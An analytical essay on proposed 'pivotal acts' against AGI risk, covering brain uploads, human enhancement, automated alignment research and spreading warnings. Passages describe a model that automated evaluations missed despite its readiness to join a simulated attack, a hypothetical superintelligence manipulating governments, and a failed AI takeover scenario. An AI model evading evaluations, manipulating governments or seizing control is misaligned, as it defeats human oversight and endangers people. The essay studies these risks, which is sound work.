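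Uploads could also make peace in ways that states can't today. Treaties on dangerous technology tend to fail because governments don't want a rival's inspectors to learn their secrets. Shulman proposes joint inspection teams with copies from each ruling lineage. They would run inside an open-source program that protects them from tampering, and all members would watch the same sensory feeds. Each could raise the alarm independently, but only in public messages too short to hide coded information. The program would regularly return the inspectors to their saved states, so they would forget anything they had seen that wasn't a violation. A state could then admit inspectors everywhere without revealing its secrets. If more and more powers joined, the arrangement would grow into a singleton.

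There could be one such inspector for every resident. Shulman noted that the same staff could enforce a weapons ban, uphold a liberal constitution, or run a permanent totalitarian state. He thought uploads would probably try to form a singleton if they could, to escape the kind of competition Bostrom had warned about. He called his own paper a very brief sketch.

In his reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, the economist Robin Hanson suspected that Shulman pictured a mind's values as a small file that could easily be stored in a million places. Hanson doubted that values can be separated so neatly from the rest of a large mind. As the parts of a large system adapt to different local circumstances, their values adapt too, so finding and removing the differences could take a lot of resources. He argued that nature and history show the same pattern, with values shared more within a brain than within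 a species, and more within a firm than within a nation. Even perfectly shared values don't guarantee that people act together well.

He also thought that copying everyone from a single version would be bad for business. Copies that work at different tasks acquire different skills, and there may be no easy way to merge those skills into one mind. The version that is best on average may be much worse at each task than the specialist. Evolution has already fitted humans to work in loyal teams, so using tests to select for even more loyalty would probably reduce something else, such as mental agility.

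Hanson thought that most of the gains Shulman describes could be achieved through property, contracts and trade. An upload could agree before copying that the copy will start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay its way. Uploads would need property rights in any case, to keep other lineages from robbing or enslaving them. He granted that all the workers in some range of tasks may be copies of one intensely trained upload, which would help them coordinate a little. He concluded that this would make organisations somewhat larger, but nowhere near the size of a civilisation.

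Hanson's objections are strongest against the claim that market competition alone would produce a world-spanning superorganism. An economy needs specialists who keep learning, and resets erase what they have learned. But a police force or an inspectorate needs much less learning, because its members can do short, repetitive work. Forgetting also makes them acceptable to the people they inspect. Hanson's alternative assumes courts that enforce property and contract. Rival states have no court above them, so his alternative offers no protection against the war in Shulman's example.

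Shulman shows that uploads would be unusually well equipped to build a controlling structure, if copying and resetting work as he supposes, but not that they would have to build one. His evolutionary argument also needs a large population of uploads competing for hardware, and fifty researchers who finish within a week would never form one. They would move towards a singleton only if they decided to. They would have the means to make themselves into an army of officials, and nothing in the proposal prevents this.

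### Whom to upload, and whether they would stay trustworthy

Shulman advised shaping the first uploads through careful selection, testing and cultivation. In the discussion under his essay, Mayer agreed that the choice of person matters a great deal, and said there were fewer than ten people he would be really confident in uploading. That is well short of fifty, though copies could make up the difference. But fifty copies of one person would share that person's blind spots, so they would be poor at catching one another's mistakes.

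Mayer also worried about an upload's sanity. A person running a million times faster than everyone else would be alone, since a reply that takes a friend a minute to type would seem to take nearly two years. Besides loneliness, he listed the strangeness of meeting one's own clones, editing oneself, changing speed, and stopping whenever another program needs the processor. Fifty colleagues running at the same speed would have each other's company, but they would be cut off from everyone else for what felt like generations.

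The software might also be slightly wrong. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* is a 2026 memo whose author claims the ideas but credits Claude, Anthropic's AI model, with helping on the text and writing most of the appendices. It distinguishes the rules for how neurons respond from moment to moment from those for how they change as a person learns. The moment-to-moment rules seem robust, since patients who have lost much of their brain tissue can still think and speak. The learning rules are delicate, since antidepressants alter emotional processing and sedatives such as benzodiazepines impair memory. An upload with slightly wrong learning rules might resemble the original at first and then change like someone on a drug that never wears off. The memo calls it quite possible that an uploaded person would be effectively drunk or insane.

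High speed helps with testing, because an upload running at 10,000 times normal speed lives through two years in less than two hours. Testers could then examine two years of behaviour, but nobody knows how a healthy mind behaves after a century of this work.

Shulman's remedy for drift does not suit researchers. An inspector can return to a saved state every evening, but a researcher who did so would forget the research. Shulman allows for new snapshots after a worker has learned something, but these would preserve any change in values along with the new knowledge. The uploads could instead use fresh copies of their original selves as auditors. An auditor could study for ten years, enough to follow much of what the long-running researchers had done, in about nine hours of outside time. The auditor's values could also change during those ten years, though that is far less time than the researchers'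 190 years.

### How far brain emulation has got

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) calls a model an emulation only if it produces a brain's behaviour through the same internal causes as the brain. A language model trained on someone's diary may imitate the writer well, but it would most likely make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, so it only simulates the person. An emulation needs a map of the brain's wiring, recordings of activity in living neurons, and a computer model that combines the two.

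| Animal | Neurons | Best wiring map | Most advanced running model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | Complete | Basic movement, no learning |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Complete, for both sexes | Responses such as feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 mm³ of cortex, with about 120,000 neurons | Nearly ten million neurons of the cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 mm³ of cortex, with 104 neurons fully checked | 86 billion simplified neurons with guessed wiring |

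The field's main success is a complete map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, announced in *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, September 2026). With over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, it was the largest brain map yet by number of neurons. To make such a map, researchers cut the brain into very thin slices, image each under an electron microscope, trace every neuron through the stack with AI, and correct the errors by hand.

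A map of a brain's connections is not enough to simulate it. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, explains how much the builders of a well-known 2024 fly model had to add. They took from the map only which neurons connect and at how many points. Another model predicted the type of each connection, and the builders gave every neuron the same firing threshold and timing because nobody can measure these cell by cell. When they stimulated the virtual fly's sugar sensors, activity spread to the neuron that extends the proboscis, as it should. Tests on living flies confirmed some of the model's other predictions and refuted some.

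In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems said it had uploaded a fruit fly, after connecting a model of the fly brain to a simulated body. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company had released the brain model, which already existed, but had not released the new work connecting it to the body. It planned to emulate a mouse within two years. After a second wave of fly videos in September, the neuroscientist Mineault (2026) wrote in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that nobody had uploaded a fly. Most of the demonstrations whose source he could find did not cover the whole path from sensation to movement.

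Forecasts for a full wiring map of the mouse brain vary widely. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay that accompanied the 2025 report, Schons says that recent advances offer a path to one in about five years for $100 million. MIT's McGovern Institute reports an estimate of another 10 to 15 years. Simulation has moved ahead of mapping. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* describes a simulation run on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, with 26 billion synapses across 86 connected regions.

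The one cubic millimetre of human cortex is less than a millionth of a brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that storing images of a whole brain would take 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes). Mapping costs have fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm map to roughly $100 in recent projects on small animals. Mapping a human brain for $1 billion would require a cost of about one cent per neuron. A simple extrapolation by Asimov Press puts the first human map at about $100 billion. The 2026 memo suggests perhaps $4 billion for the imaging, using a microscope set-up that nobody has yet assembled.

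The largest attempt to simulate a human-sized brain, at Fudan University in 2024, used 14,000 GPUs and ran at 1/120 of real speed for about five minutes of simulated time. Its builders extrapolated the wiring from a brain scan far too coarse to show individual cells. Fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* and Schons both put a human emulation a few decades away. Januszewski and Jain say only that modelling the human brain "remains out of reach".

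Speed is a separate problem. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* puts the hardware for one real-time emulation at 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip common in AI data centres, and the top speed at about five times real time. The chip count comes from an appendix that Claude mostly wrote, so it deserves caution. The speed limit arises because a detailed model updates its neurons every tenth of a millisecond of simulated time, and all the chips have to synchronise before the next update. At five times real time, they have 20 microseconds for each step. At 10,000 times, they would have 10 nanoseconds, in which light travels three metres, and at a million times, light would travel only three centimetres per step. A design that exploited the natural delays between distant parts of the brain could loosen the limit. Today's data centres are nowhere near either of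 those higher speeds, so both proposals depend on a kind of computer that does not exist.

### Whether dangerous AI would come first

A common objection is that anyone able to run human minds at these speeds could already build something worse. The machine that runs an upload can run any AI program that needs no more computing power, and the brain did not evolve to run efficiently on chips. The memo estimates that an emulation needs 3 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, and compares this with Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that 10¹⁵ might be enough to match the brain's cognitive work. If both are right, the hardware for one upload could run several hundred AI systems of human ability.

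The scan itself is another danger. Arbital's list of existential catastrophes includes a human brain scan detailed enough to reveal the algorithms of the cortex and cerebellum, after which someone quickly builds a misaligned AI on the same principles. The 2026 memo estimates that investing $100 million in emulation before AGI would bring AGI forward by only about a day. This estimate is reassuring about modest research budgets, but it is much weaker evidence about what would follow a working scan.

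A further difficulty with Arbital's version is that it starts with an AI that can do advanced neuroscience and build nanotechnology, which is already close to what people fear. Its defenders reply that the AI could build a general scanning system, which people would test on simple tissue and then on larger and larger animals before using it on a person, so the AI itself would never have to work on human minds. Even so, someone would first have to align a very capable AI well enough to trust what it builds.

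*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* concludes that emulation will probably arrive after AGI, by at least about a year even with superintelligent help. Neurons in a dish take one to three months to mature before anyone can use them to study the learning rules. Trials on mice come next, and chemically preparing a human brain takes at least several weeks. The author doubts that a superintelligence would find a fundamentally better way to scan, but admits to not having tried hard to imagine one. Arbital's nanotechnology would be such a way, so the two sources disagree about what a very capable AI could do, and neither has evidence that settles it.

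If the memo is right, uploads could matter to the outcome only if the world stopped further AGI development while someone made them. Its author sees a global moratorium as the most favorable scenario for the idea. The proposal would then need a controlling structure before the act as well as after it. If building the uploads took twelve months and the moratorium had a constant hazard of collapse of one in twelve per month, the probability that it would last long enough would be e⁻¹, or about 37 percent. The author guesses that there is only a 1 percent chance that the world both keeps a moratorium and has a use for uploads.

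### The four questions

1. Whom does the act make powerful? Whoever owns the hardware can pause, copy, edit or delete the researchers, and so has more power over them than any employer has over staff. In Arbital's version the operators also have an AI that can build nanotechnology, which might be enough for a takeover without any uploads. Mayer's upload has nobody above him if he owns his own machine.

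2. What must happen next? The uploads must solve alignment, and somebody outside must then act on the solution. If each of the fifty wrote one report a month, they would produce about 114,000 reports in a week of outside time. No outsider could check them all. People would have to take the conclusions largely on trust, or rely on a summary by the same uploads.

3. What then holds the danger down? The proposal leaves this open: it could be an aligned AGI, a cheap safe method that everyone adopts, or the uploads themselves as inspectors. Until one of these is in place the danger continues, and how much that matters depends on speed. With the illustrative hazard of 0.2 a year, a week's wait costs about 0.4 percent. At five times normal speed, the same 190 years of research would take 38 years, and the chance of surviving them would be about one in two thousand.

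4. Who could misuse it, and who could end it? The owners could misuse it, and so could the uploads or anyone who stole a copy. In principle, ending it takes only a switch. But if the people at the switch need a day to notice that something is wrong, the uploads have had 27 years. The operators could instead pause the researchers after every month of their time, which at full speed comes round every four and a half minutes, and spend a day reviewing each month's work. The 190 years would then take more than six years, and at the same hazard the chance of surviving that long is about 29 percent.

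## Smarter people and automated alignment research

Two other acts also supply better problem-solvers. One makes people more intelligent, and the other hands alignment research to AI systems. Neither gives anyone power over other developers, so the danger can end only through what the problem-solvers find or what somebody does with it.

### How smart the enhanced people would have to be

Arbital's bar for enhancement is that the best enhanced people must be clearly smarter than the smartest unenhanced people. An extremely expensive treatment that adds 5 IQ points and doesn't work reliably on people who are already very able falls well short. A widely used gene therapy that brought everyone up to at least 120 is a borderline case. Arbital gives no reason, but presumably such a therapy would do a lot of good without making the smartest people any smarter, and alignment may need someone smarter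 than they are.

The best-studied method is embryo selection. A couple produces several embryos by in vitro fertilisation, a laboratory scores each one by adding up the predicted small effects of many genetic variants, and the couple implants the embryo with the highest score. *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, estimated the possible gain in IQ. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, so its variance is 225. Shulman and Bostrom assumed that common variants account for at most half of that variance, and that half of this share shows up as differences between siblings. The variance among one couple's embryos is then 225 × ½ × ½, or about 56, and the standard deviation is 7.5 points. The expected gain from choosing among n embryos is 7.5 points times the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution.

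| Embryos to choose from | Expected maximum, in standard deviations | Gain with a perfect score (7.5 points per deviation) | Gain if the score explains 5% of the variance (2.4 points per deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 | 7.7 |

The third column assumes that the laboratory knows the exact effect of every relevant variant. The last column illustrates how much smaller the gain is with a weaker score. Geneticists have since found that such scores also predict differences between siblings less well than differences between strangers, because part of their accuracy comes from family background. Some embryos never lead to a birth, and a couple is far more likely to have ten embryos than a hundred.

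None of these gains is close to meeting Arbital's bar. If IQ scores followed a bell curve far beyond the range that tests can measure, the smartest of eight billion people would score about 195. Choosing the best of a hundred embryos would raise the average child of ordinary parents to 119. Even if the selected children varied as much as everybody else, it would take about five million of them to expect one to reach 195. Starting with very able parents would help. So would repeating the selection over several generations in the laboratory, which could add tens of points but requires making healthy human eggs and sperm from stem cells.

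### Connecting adult brains to computers

Some people favor brain-computer interfaces because they don't want to wait for enhanced children to grow up. A May 2026 proposal aims to produce people three to six standard deviations beyond the most capable people alive in the abilities that matter for this problem. The implants would either connect a person to an external processor that works as additional cortex or let a group of experts exchange thoughts directly through a translating model. The author expects such a person either to find a way of aligning AI or to negotiate a pause. He or she gives ten people with implants about a 30 percent chance of managing a pivotal act, assuming somebody has already solved the hardware.

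That is a demanding condition. In one trial, a person with motor neurone disease, who could no longer speak intelligibly, communicated at 62 words a minute through implants with 256 electrode channels. The computer got 9.1 percent of words wrong with a vocabulary of 50 words and 23.8 percent with one of 125,000. The proposal calls for about a million times as many channels. The computer also only decoded speech that the patient was already trying to produce, which is very different from improving the patient's thinking. The proposal's author cited another experiment as evidence that a computer can anticipate speech, but conceded the misreading after a reader pointed out that the computer had only chosen among ten short phrases. Another critic saw no compelling case that any computation, once connected to a brain, would make it much better at philosophical problems.

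Shulman (2023), in *Comment on 'We have to upgrade'*, doubted that large gains are feasible in adults, because much of the variation in ability arises while the brain is developing. He also thought that the enhancements on offer could not keep people level with AGI for more than a few weeks or months, since the AI would go on improving. Their benefit would therefore have to come from better early decisions, such as aligning the first AGI successfully. One use he mentioned for an interface was letting American and Chinese leaders verify each other's honesty about an AGI treaty. This use would help to build a controlling structure without requiring anyone to be smarter.

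Supporters usually add that enhanced people would at least have human values. A reply to the forum question *Why not to solve alignment by making superintelligent humans* gives this as a reason to prefer them to machines. A commenter on *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* objected that nobody knows how to make a mind, even a human one, more intelligent while keeping its preferences fixed. This objection is stronger against an interface that rewires an adult's brain than against embryo selection, which produces a child within or near the ordinary range of human variation. With either method, some enhanced people may prefer building AGI to making it safe, and if enhancement speeds up both kinds of work equally, it changes little.

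### The twenty-year wait

Selected children need about twenty years to grow up and learn the field, and then more time to solve the problem. With the illustrative hazard of 0.2 a year, the chance of surviving twenty years is e⁻⁴, or about 2 percent. Even at a tenth of that hazard, the chance of a catastrophe before the children start work is about a third.

So unless AGI is decades away, a halt has to come first. If the halt has a 5 percent chance of collapsing each year, it has a 36 percent chance of lasting twenty years and a 21 percent chance of lasting thirty. A 90 percent chance of lasting thirty years would require a yearly chance of collapse of about one in 285. As with uploads, a controlling structure would have to be in place before the act.

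Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, accept that order. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they call for a worldwide halt and describe human enhancement as a promising way to use the time. Enhancement could give the halt an end, since people who could solve alignment could also say when it was safe to resume, but it would not replace the halt. Funding for enhancement is also scarce. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, one of the few funders with a programme for it, planned to give between $2 million and $4 million in 2026.

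### Handing the research to AI

Unlike people, AI systems don't need years to grow up before they can do research. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* recounts that OpenAI's Superalignment team set out in 2023 to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". Jan Leike, who co-led that team and now leads one at Anthropic, considers this much easier than aligning a system smarter than people. The system would only have to be as good at alignment research as its makers, and they would have to trust it more than themselves.

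Progress in automating alignment research depends on the kind of work. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) distinguishes between running experiments, working out what to aim for and how to measure it, and making a particular system more aligned. He puts the design of benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers score models on, in the second kind, and thinks it is often the hardest part of experimental research.

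The best results come from work where benchmarks already exist. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) studied ten common failures, including deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's rules). For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a way to retrain a small open model, trained it for about half an hour on one GPU, saw the score and tried again.

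For each benchmark, the evaluators measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. They then took the geometric mean of these three to five shares, so a method that left any one benchmark unimproved scored zero overall. The agents never saw the test questions and did not know that one further benchmark existed.

The best methods closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure, according to Diario TI's *Un estudio de Anthropic explora cómo la IA puede mejorar la seguridad*. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.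 An agent cost about $4 an hour, and a researcher $150.

This comparison is biased in the agents' favor, because the researchers submitted one idea and could not revise it after seeing a result, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues do not treat the two results as directly comparable.

They also had one model try to align a slightly more capable one, which is closer to what the proposal needs. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training, and closed 65 percent of the gap on an automated audit. The released model, after Anthropic's full training, reached 72 percent. The audit covers only the ten failures, and nobody tested whether the improvement would survive further training on other tasks.

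Results like these don't always transfer. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, agents looked for ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. On a scale where 1 means the stronger model reaches its full ability, two human researchers got to 0.23 in seven days, and nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 got to 0.97 in five more days. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the winning method then produced no statistically significant improvement in one of Anthropic's production models.

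Open-ended research has gone much worse. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas of language models, and the other was about detecting when data no longer resemble what a model learned from. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the AI model itself, and separate credit for GPUs. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results as conference reviewers, giving a 2 and a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

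The agents did all the engineering, and the human researchers found the agents' opening hypotheses sensible. But the agents tested those hypotheses on small or hand-picked data and dropped them too early. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. An AI reviewer rejected draft after draft, often for the same reasons the human researchers gave later, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. Both agents stopped with more than half of the model budget unspent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which repeated one of the experiments, managed its budget differently but failed in much the same way.

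Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers to the same questions. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, and they could not test Anthropic's strongest model. Still, the main agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the model that did so well on the ten failures, so the difference is largely due to the task. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) similarly found that people working with research agents on new benchmarks still mattered most in choosing ideas. Chen and colleagues found that starting an agent from a human idea made no difference, but their agents already had benchmarks to work towards.

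### Errors that nobody notices

Better agents might close this gap within a few model generations. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem that would remain even then, and even if no agent tried to sabotage the work. Somebody has to decide from the accumulated evidence whether the next system is safe to run. No benchmark can settle that, because the only direct test is to give the system a chance to do serious harm. Human judgement on such questions is unreliable, and agents that learn from human approval will tend to make the mistakes that people don't catch.

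They also worry about combining results. Suppose five tests each miss a misaligned system half the time. If the tests fail independently, all five miss it about 3 percent of the time. If they share a blind spot, all five can miss it half the time, in which case five clean results are no better evidence than one. Agents built from the same model and data are more likely to share blind spots than researchers from different laboratories. In most sciences, later work corrects such errors, but here a mistaken verdict could lead someone to release the system before the error is found.

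*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) mentions that Anthropic's automated evaluations have already failed to detect severe misalignment in a version of a model that was strongly inclined to join a simulated attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The paper also warns that training on tasks with checkable answers may make AI systems better at advancing AI than at aligning it. If so, automating research would speed up the development of dangerous systems more than the work of making them safe.

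The research is still useful because the agents cheaply fix failures that people can already measure. But the proposal counts as pivotal only if the agents can also do the part of the research that nobody has a score for, and if people can tell when the agents have done it.

### Whether a solution would end the danger

Enhanced people or AI agents might solve alignment and publish the method. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), the researcher Seth Herd argued that this might not be enough, even if every developer used the method.

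1. Developers will probably align the first AGIs to follow their owners' orders. That is easier than giving an AGI good values of its own, and more attractive to whoever pays for it.
2. Unless somebody stops the others, more and more people will own one.
3. An AGI that can improve itself may give a decisive advantage to whoever attacks first, so even owners who want peace have reason to fear the rest.
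4. Sooner or later, one of them attacks.

If twenty owners each had a 0.1 percent chance a year of starting such an attack, and nobody could stop it, humanity would have about a 13 percent chance of getting through a century. With two hundred owners, it would have the same chance of getting through ten years. Alignment makes the machines do what their owners want, so it would not prevent an attack that an owner wanted.

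Herd accepted that this outcome is not inevitable, and there are two good replies. First, the spread may stop early. Governments are unlikely to let private owners multiply once they understand what an AGI can do, and a handful of powers can bargain with each other in a way that hundreds can't. Second, the attacker would not have the only AGI. The other owners' AGIs would be watching for attacks and might defeat them.

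The first reply mostly concedes Mayer's point, because an agreement that restricts AGI to a few parties and enforces this on everyone else is a controlling structure. The second reply doesn't, but it works only if defence can keep up with attack. The danger Herd describes, like Bostrom's evolutionary scenarios, falls outside Mayer's claim, because an AGI that carries out a murderous order is doing what its owner intended and so isn't misaligned.

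A simpler case leaves out misuse and stays within the claim. Suppose nineteen of twenty developers adopt the solution and become perfectly safe, while one refuses, perhaps because it thinks the method is too expensive, distrusts the people who published it, or believes its own system is already safe. If that developer has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the chance of surviving is about 90 percent over a decade and 37 percent over a century, the same as under a ban that stops only nineteen of the twenty.

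The chance of survival then depends on how long the hold-out stays out. If it adopts the method after ten years and nobody takes its place, the chance stays at 90 percent from then on. If instead one more hold-out appears every decade, as the ability to build AGI spreads, the total hazard over the century is 0.1 × (1 + 2 + … + 10), or 5.5, and the chance of survival is about 0.4 percent.

There are several ways to deal with a hold-out without ruling it. Researchers could make the method so cheap that there is no reason to refuse it, the other developers could buy the company, or their AGIs could contain whatever the hold-out builds. If they contained nine failures out of ten, the chance of surviving the century would be back at 90 percent. If all of this fails, someone has to be able to make the last developer stop. A solution to alignment therefore leaves the controlling structure with much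 less to do, and may make the structure unnecessary.

### Answers to the four questions

1. Whom does the act make powerful? Embryo selection makes nobody powerful for twenty years, and then produces a small group of unusually able adults. With an interface, whoever runs the computer at the other end has access to somebody's thoughts. Automated research strengthens the company that owns the agents, which can also set them to work on making its AI more capable.

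2. What must happen next? The problem-solvers have to succeed, other people have to be able to tell that they have, and developers have to use the result. For selected children, a halt must also hold until they have finished. For AI agents, the most doubtful step is the checking, since a wrong answer that convinces everybody is worse than no answer.

3. What then holds the danger down? Neither proposal specifies it. It could be a safe method so cheap that everyone adopts it, an agreement among the few who own AGIs, or the halt itself, kept in place because nobody solved the problem. Only the first could do without an enforcer, and it still leaves Herd's problem of what the owners want.

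4. Who could misuse it, and who could end it? A government could select embryos for obedience along with intelligence. A method that makes an AGI follow orders works just as well for a tyrant. Any power strong enough to break the halt could end the enhancement plan by doing so, and nobody can make the children grow up faster. A company can switch its research agents off in a moment, but it will be reluctant to while its competitors keep theirs running.

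## Spreading knowledge so that nobody builds the dangerous system

Uploads, enhanced people and research agents would all have to find something that other people then act on. Mayer imagines an article that would keep its readers from building a misaligned AGI by accident, and it would go directly to the people who might build one. Its author would need only the finished text and an internet connection, and no power over anyone.

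Such an article could protect its readers in two ways. It could give them a working method for building AGI safely, but somebody would first have to solve alignment, and the article would only distribute the solution. Or it could explain only the danger, so that readers would know they can't yet build AGI safely and would have to refrain. The second approach doesn't require a solution to alignment, but every reader would have to keep forgoing something valuable.

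### Mayer's conditions

In the discussion under the essay, a reader asked whether publishing the article would still count as a pivotal act if nobody could stop a person who wanted to destroy the world. Mayer said it would, provided that its contents reach everyone who might create a misaligned AGI by accident, now and in the future, and that none of these people want to create one on purpose.

He thought the act might work even without the second condition, because so many people who understood the danger could probably push through effective regulation. There are already signs of such pressure. The Institute for Progress reports that in July 2026 over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research. But in this case regulators would be the ones preventing the dangerous system, and the article would only start the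 campaign for regulation.

The two conditions also miss a case between accident and intent. In Bostrom's race to superintelligence, a developer may understand the danger perfectly and want a safe AGI, yet launch too early for fear of a more reckless rival. More knowledge of alignment wouldn't help, because the developer would still have no reason to trust the rival. It would help if each could see that the other understood the danger and was holding back, but they would need a way to check.

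### How complete the coverage has to be

Suppose 10,000 people are capable of building AGI, and each independently has a 99.9 percent chance of being convinced by the article. On average, ten people remain unconvinced. The chance that everyone is convinced is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.005 percent.

| Success with each reader | People left on average | Chance that nobody is left |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 10 | about 0.005% |
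| 99.99% | 1 | about 37% |
| 99.999% | 0.1 | about 90% |

For the article to have a 90 percent chance of working on every reader, its chance of failing with any one reader can be at most about 1 in 95,000. Teachers fail far more often than that when the material takes effort to understand.

The independence assumption matters because people in one company or country tend to accept or reject an idea together. If the 10,000 people came in ten blocks of a thousand, and each block had a 99.9 percent chance of all its members accepting the article together, the average number who rejected it would still be ten, but there would be a 99 percent chance that nobody did. In the remaining 1 percent of cases, a thousand or more people would reject the article, and they would already be working together.

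The number of people needed to build an AGI also matters. Ten unconvinced engineers scattered across large projects could do little if their colleagues understood the danger and refused to help. But people who reject a warning can find each other, and an unconvinced founder can hire them. As AI systems take over more of the work, such a founder needs fewer people.

The persuasion would have to continue indefinitely, because new people keep entering the field. If a thousand enter each year, an average of one a year will remain unconvinced, and the chance of convincing every newcomer for ten years is again about 0.005 percent. An explanation written for one kind of AI system might also be wrong about the next, so somebody would have to revise it and readers would have to trust the revision.

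### Whether beliefs in many heads are a controlling structure

The readers' shared understanding is a controlling structure only in the broadest sense. Bostrom's account of singletons includes both converging values and a self-enforcing moral code, but these work differently. The shared understanding in Mayer's article is more like converging values, the weaker of the two, so Bostrom's account does not support a stronger claim.

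Followers of a code can penalize people who break it, which converging values alone do not do. They might refuse to work for a reckless AGI project, sell it chips or share research with it. Bostrom noted that this kind of enforcement depends on how well they can monitor compliance.

A simple calculation shows why. Let G be what a project gains by breaking the code, L what it would lose if the whole world shut it out, x the share of the world that follows the code, and d the chance that the followers detect the breach. The code deters the project if

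d × x × L > G.

If a violator would lose ten times as much from total exclusion as it gains from cheating, and 80 percent of the world follows the code, the followers have to detect more than one breach in eight to deter cheating. That seems achievable for most forms of cheating. But someone who expects AGI to replace their suppliers, staff and customers has little to fear from exclusion afterwards. Their loss from exclusion, L, shrinks towards zero, so even certain detection would not deter them. The followers would have to find the project and cut it off before it succeeded.

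The readers' response to people who might build the system therefore matters more than whether we call the readers a controlling structure. They may face a colleague who has stopped discussing their work, a newcomer who hasn't read the article, or a company that has read it and continues anyway. If they do nothing, their shared understanding lowers the risk but can't keep it low. If they watch one another, report violations and exclude violators, the structure can withstand some defectors, but the readers are then enforcing a rule. This kind of power has no leader to overthrow, but it also has nobody to appeal to, so someone whom everyone wrongly suspects of a secret AGI project could lose their livelihood without a hearing.

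### A failed takeover as the lesson

Events can change minds faster than articles. Another commenter suggested to Mayer that a failed AI takeover could serve as a pivotal event, but stressed that trying to bring one about would be incredibly dumb. In this scenario, a blatantly misaligned AI tries to take over the world and narrowly fails, killing between tens of thousands and millions of people. The major powers are so frightened that they ban further AI development and prepare to use military force against any government that breaks the ban.

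Mayer replied that governments might draw the opposite lesson and build their own AGI. Even governments that understood the risk could do so, because each might think that the others were rushing and that it could do a better job. He put the chance of the hoped-for ban at much less than 50 percent and probably below 10 percent. He suspected that the commenter was predicting how governments would react by imagining himself in their place.

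History offers examples of both reactions. Bostrom points out that the League of Nations and the United Nations each grew directly out of a world war. But Hiroshima showed every government what a nuclear weapon does, and several responded by building their own. Even if the ban came about, the states enforcing it on the whole world by military force would be a controlling structure on almost any reading.

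The commenter also described a less violent version, in which someone asks a partly aligned superintelligence to do alignment research. It warns that nobody can rely on its alignment, manipulates the major governments into banning AI research, demonstrates how much more harm it could have done, and shuts itself down. This would temporarily give one machine decisive influence over every major government. Mayer still found one part of the idea promising. A powerful AI could produce rigorous mathematics or experiments showing how alignment fails, and people who saw them might stop.

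He argued that mistakes would do less harm here than in a search for a safe method. If half of the dangers on the AI's list were imaginary, developers who avoided them all would still avoid the real ones, whereas a false assurance of safety could kill everyone. He also thought it was easier to check that a described failure can happen than that nothing can fail. That seems right for persuasion, because one well-demonstrated failure might be enough to make people stop, but a developer who meant to go ahead would need a complete list.

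### Germline editing and the scientist who went ahead

Germline editing offers some evidence on whether experts hold back once they know about a danger. It means changing the genes of an embryo, egg or sperm, so that a resulting child can pass the change on. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared, as most researchers already believed, that it would be irresponsible to use the technique to produce a child until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed.

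In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. He Jiankui knew the norm and the objections to his project, but he wasn't trying to cause harm and believed the project was justified, so Mayer's two conditions don't cover his case. Some scientists abroad had known of his plans, and a few had told him privately that they disapproved, but none raised a public alarm in time, so their shared conviction did not serve as monitoring.

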